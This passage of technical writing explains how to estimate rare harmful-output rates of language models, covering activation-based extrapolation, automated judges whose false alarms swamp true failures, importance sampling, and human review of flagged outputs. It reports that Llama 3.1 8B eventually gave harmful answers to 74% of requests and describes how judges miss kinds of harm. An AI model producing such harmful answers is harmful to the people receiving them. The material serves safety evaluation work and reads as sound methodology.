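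The draws come from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the estimate is biased if the distribution's tails are wrong. The new method had less bias than extrapolation and did better under a score that penalises errors in both directions about equally, except for a tie on the two-layer model. Extrapolation did better when the score penalised underestimates much more heavily. The new method's estimates varied far less between repeated runs on one token than its errors varied between tokens, so an error bar based on repeated runs would leave out most of the error.

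### When false alarms outnumber failures

Finding rare failures among many outputs usually requires an automated judge, whose false alarms can far outnumber the failures. Suppose 10 million outputs contain 100 harmful ones, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. It then flags 90 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. The flag rate has a very narrow confidence interval but is about 100 times the true rate.

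The same problem could affect the finding that Llama 3.1 8B eventually gave a harmful answer to 74% of requests. With 10,000 outputs per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests, even if none were harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may affect their estimates.

Subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate doesn't work here, because the evaluator can't measure that rate precisely enough. Ten false alarms among 10,000 labelled harmless outputs give an estimated rate with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, about 30 times the failure rate.

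It is much more effective to have people check the flagged outputs. If they read all 10,090 and make no mistakes, they find the 90 harmful ones, a rate of 9 in a million. If they read a random 1,000, they find about nine and get the same estimate with a relative standard error of about 33%. Neither check finds the ten harmful outputs that the judge missed, which are among the almost 10 million it did not flag. If the evaluator can defend the claim that the judge catches at least 75% of harmful outputs, the total rate is between 9 and 12 in a million, before sampling error.

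False alarms are particularly damaging in importance sampling because harmless outputs have large weights. With the good proposal in the toy example, a single false alarm adds 2/400 to the estimate, which is 500 times the failure rate. This judge raises a false alarm in about 18% of samples. In the other samples, the estimate looks precise and shows no sign of the problem.

But people can easily check these samples, since the judge flags only about 180 of the 400 outputs. They could also read all 400, which would reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. Human labels can't fix the proposal, however. If the evaluator used the judge to choose the proposal, the proposal may rarely produce the kinds of harm that the judge misses. The estimate will then usually be too low, even if every label is correct.
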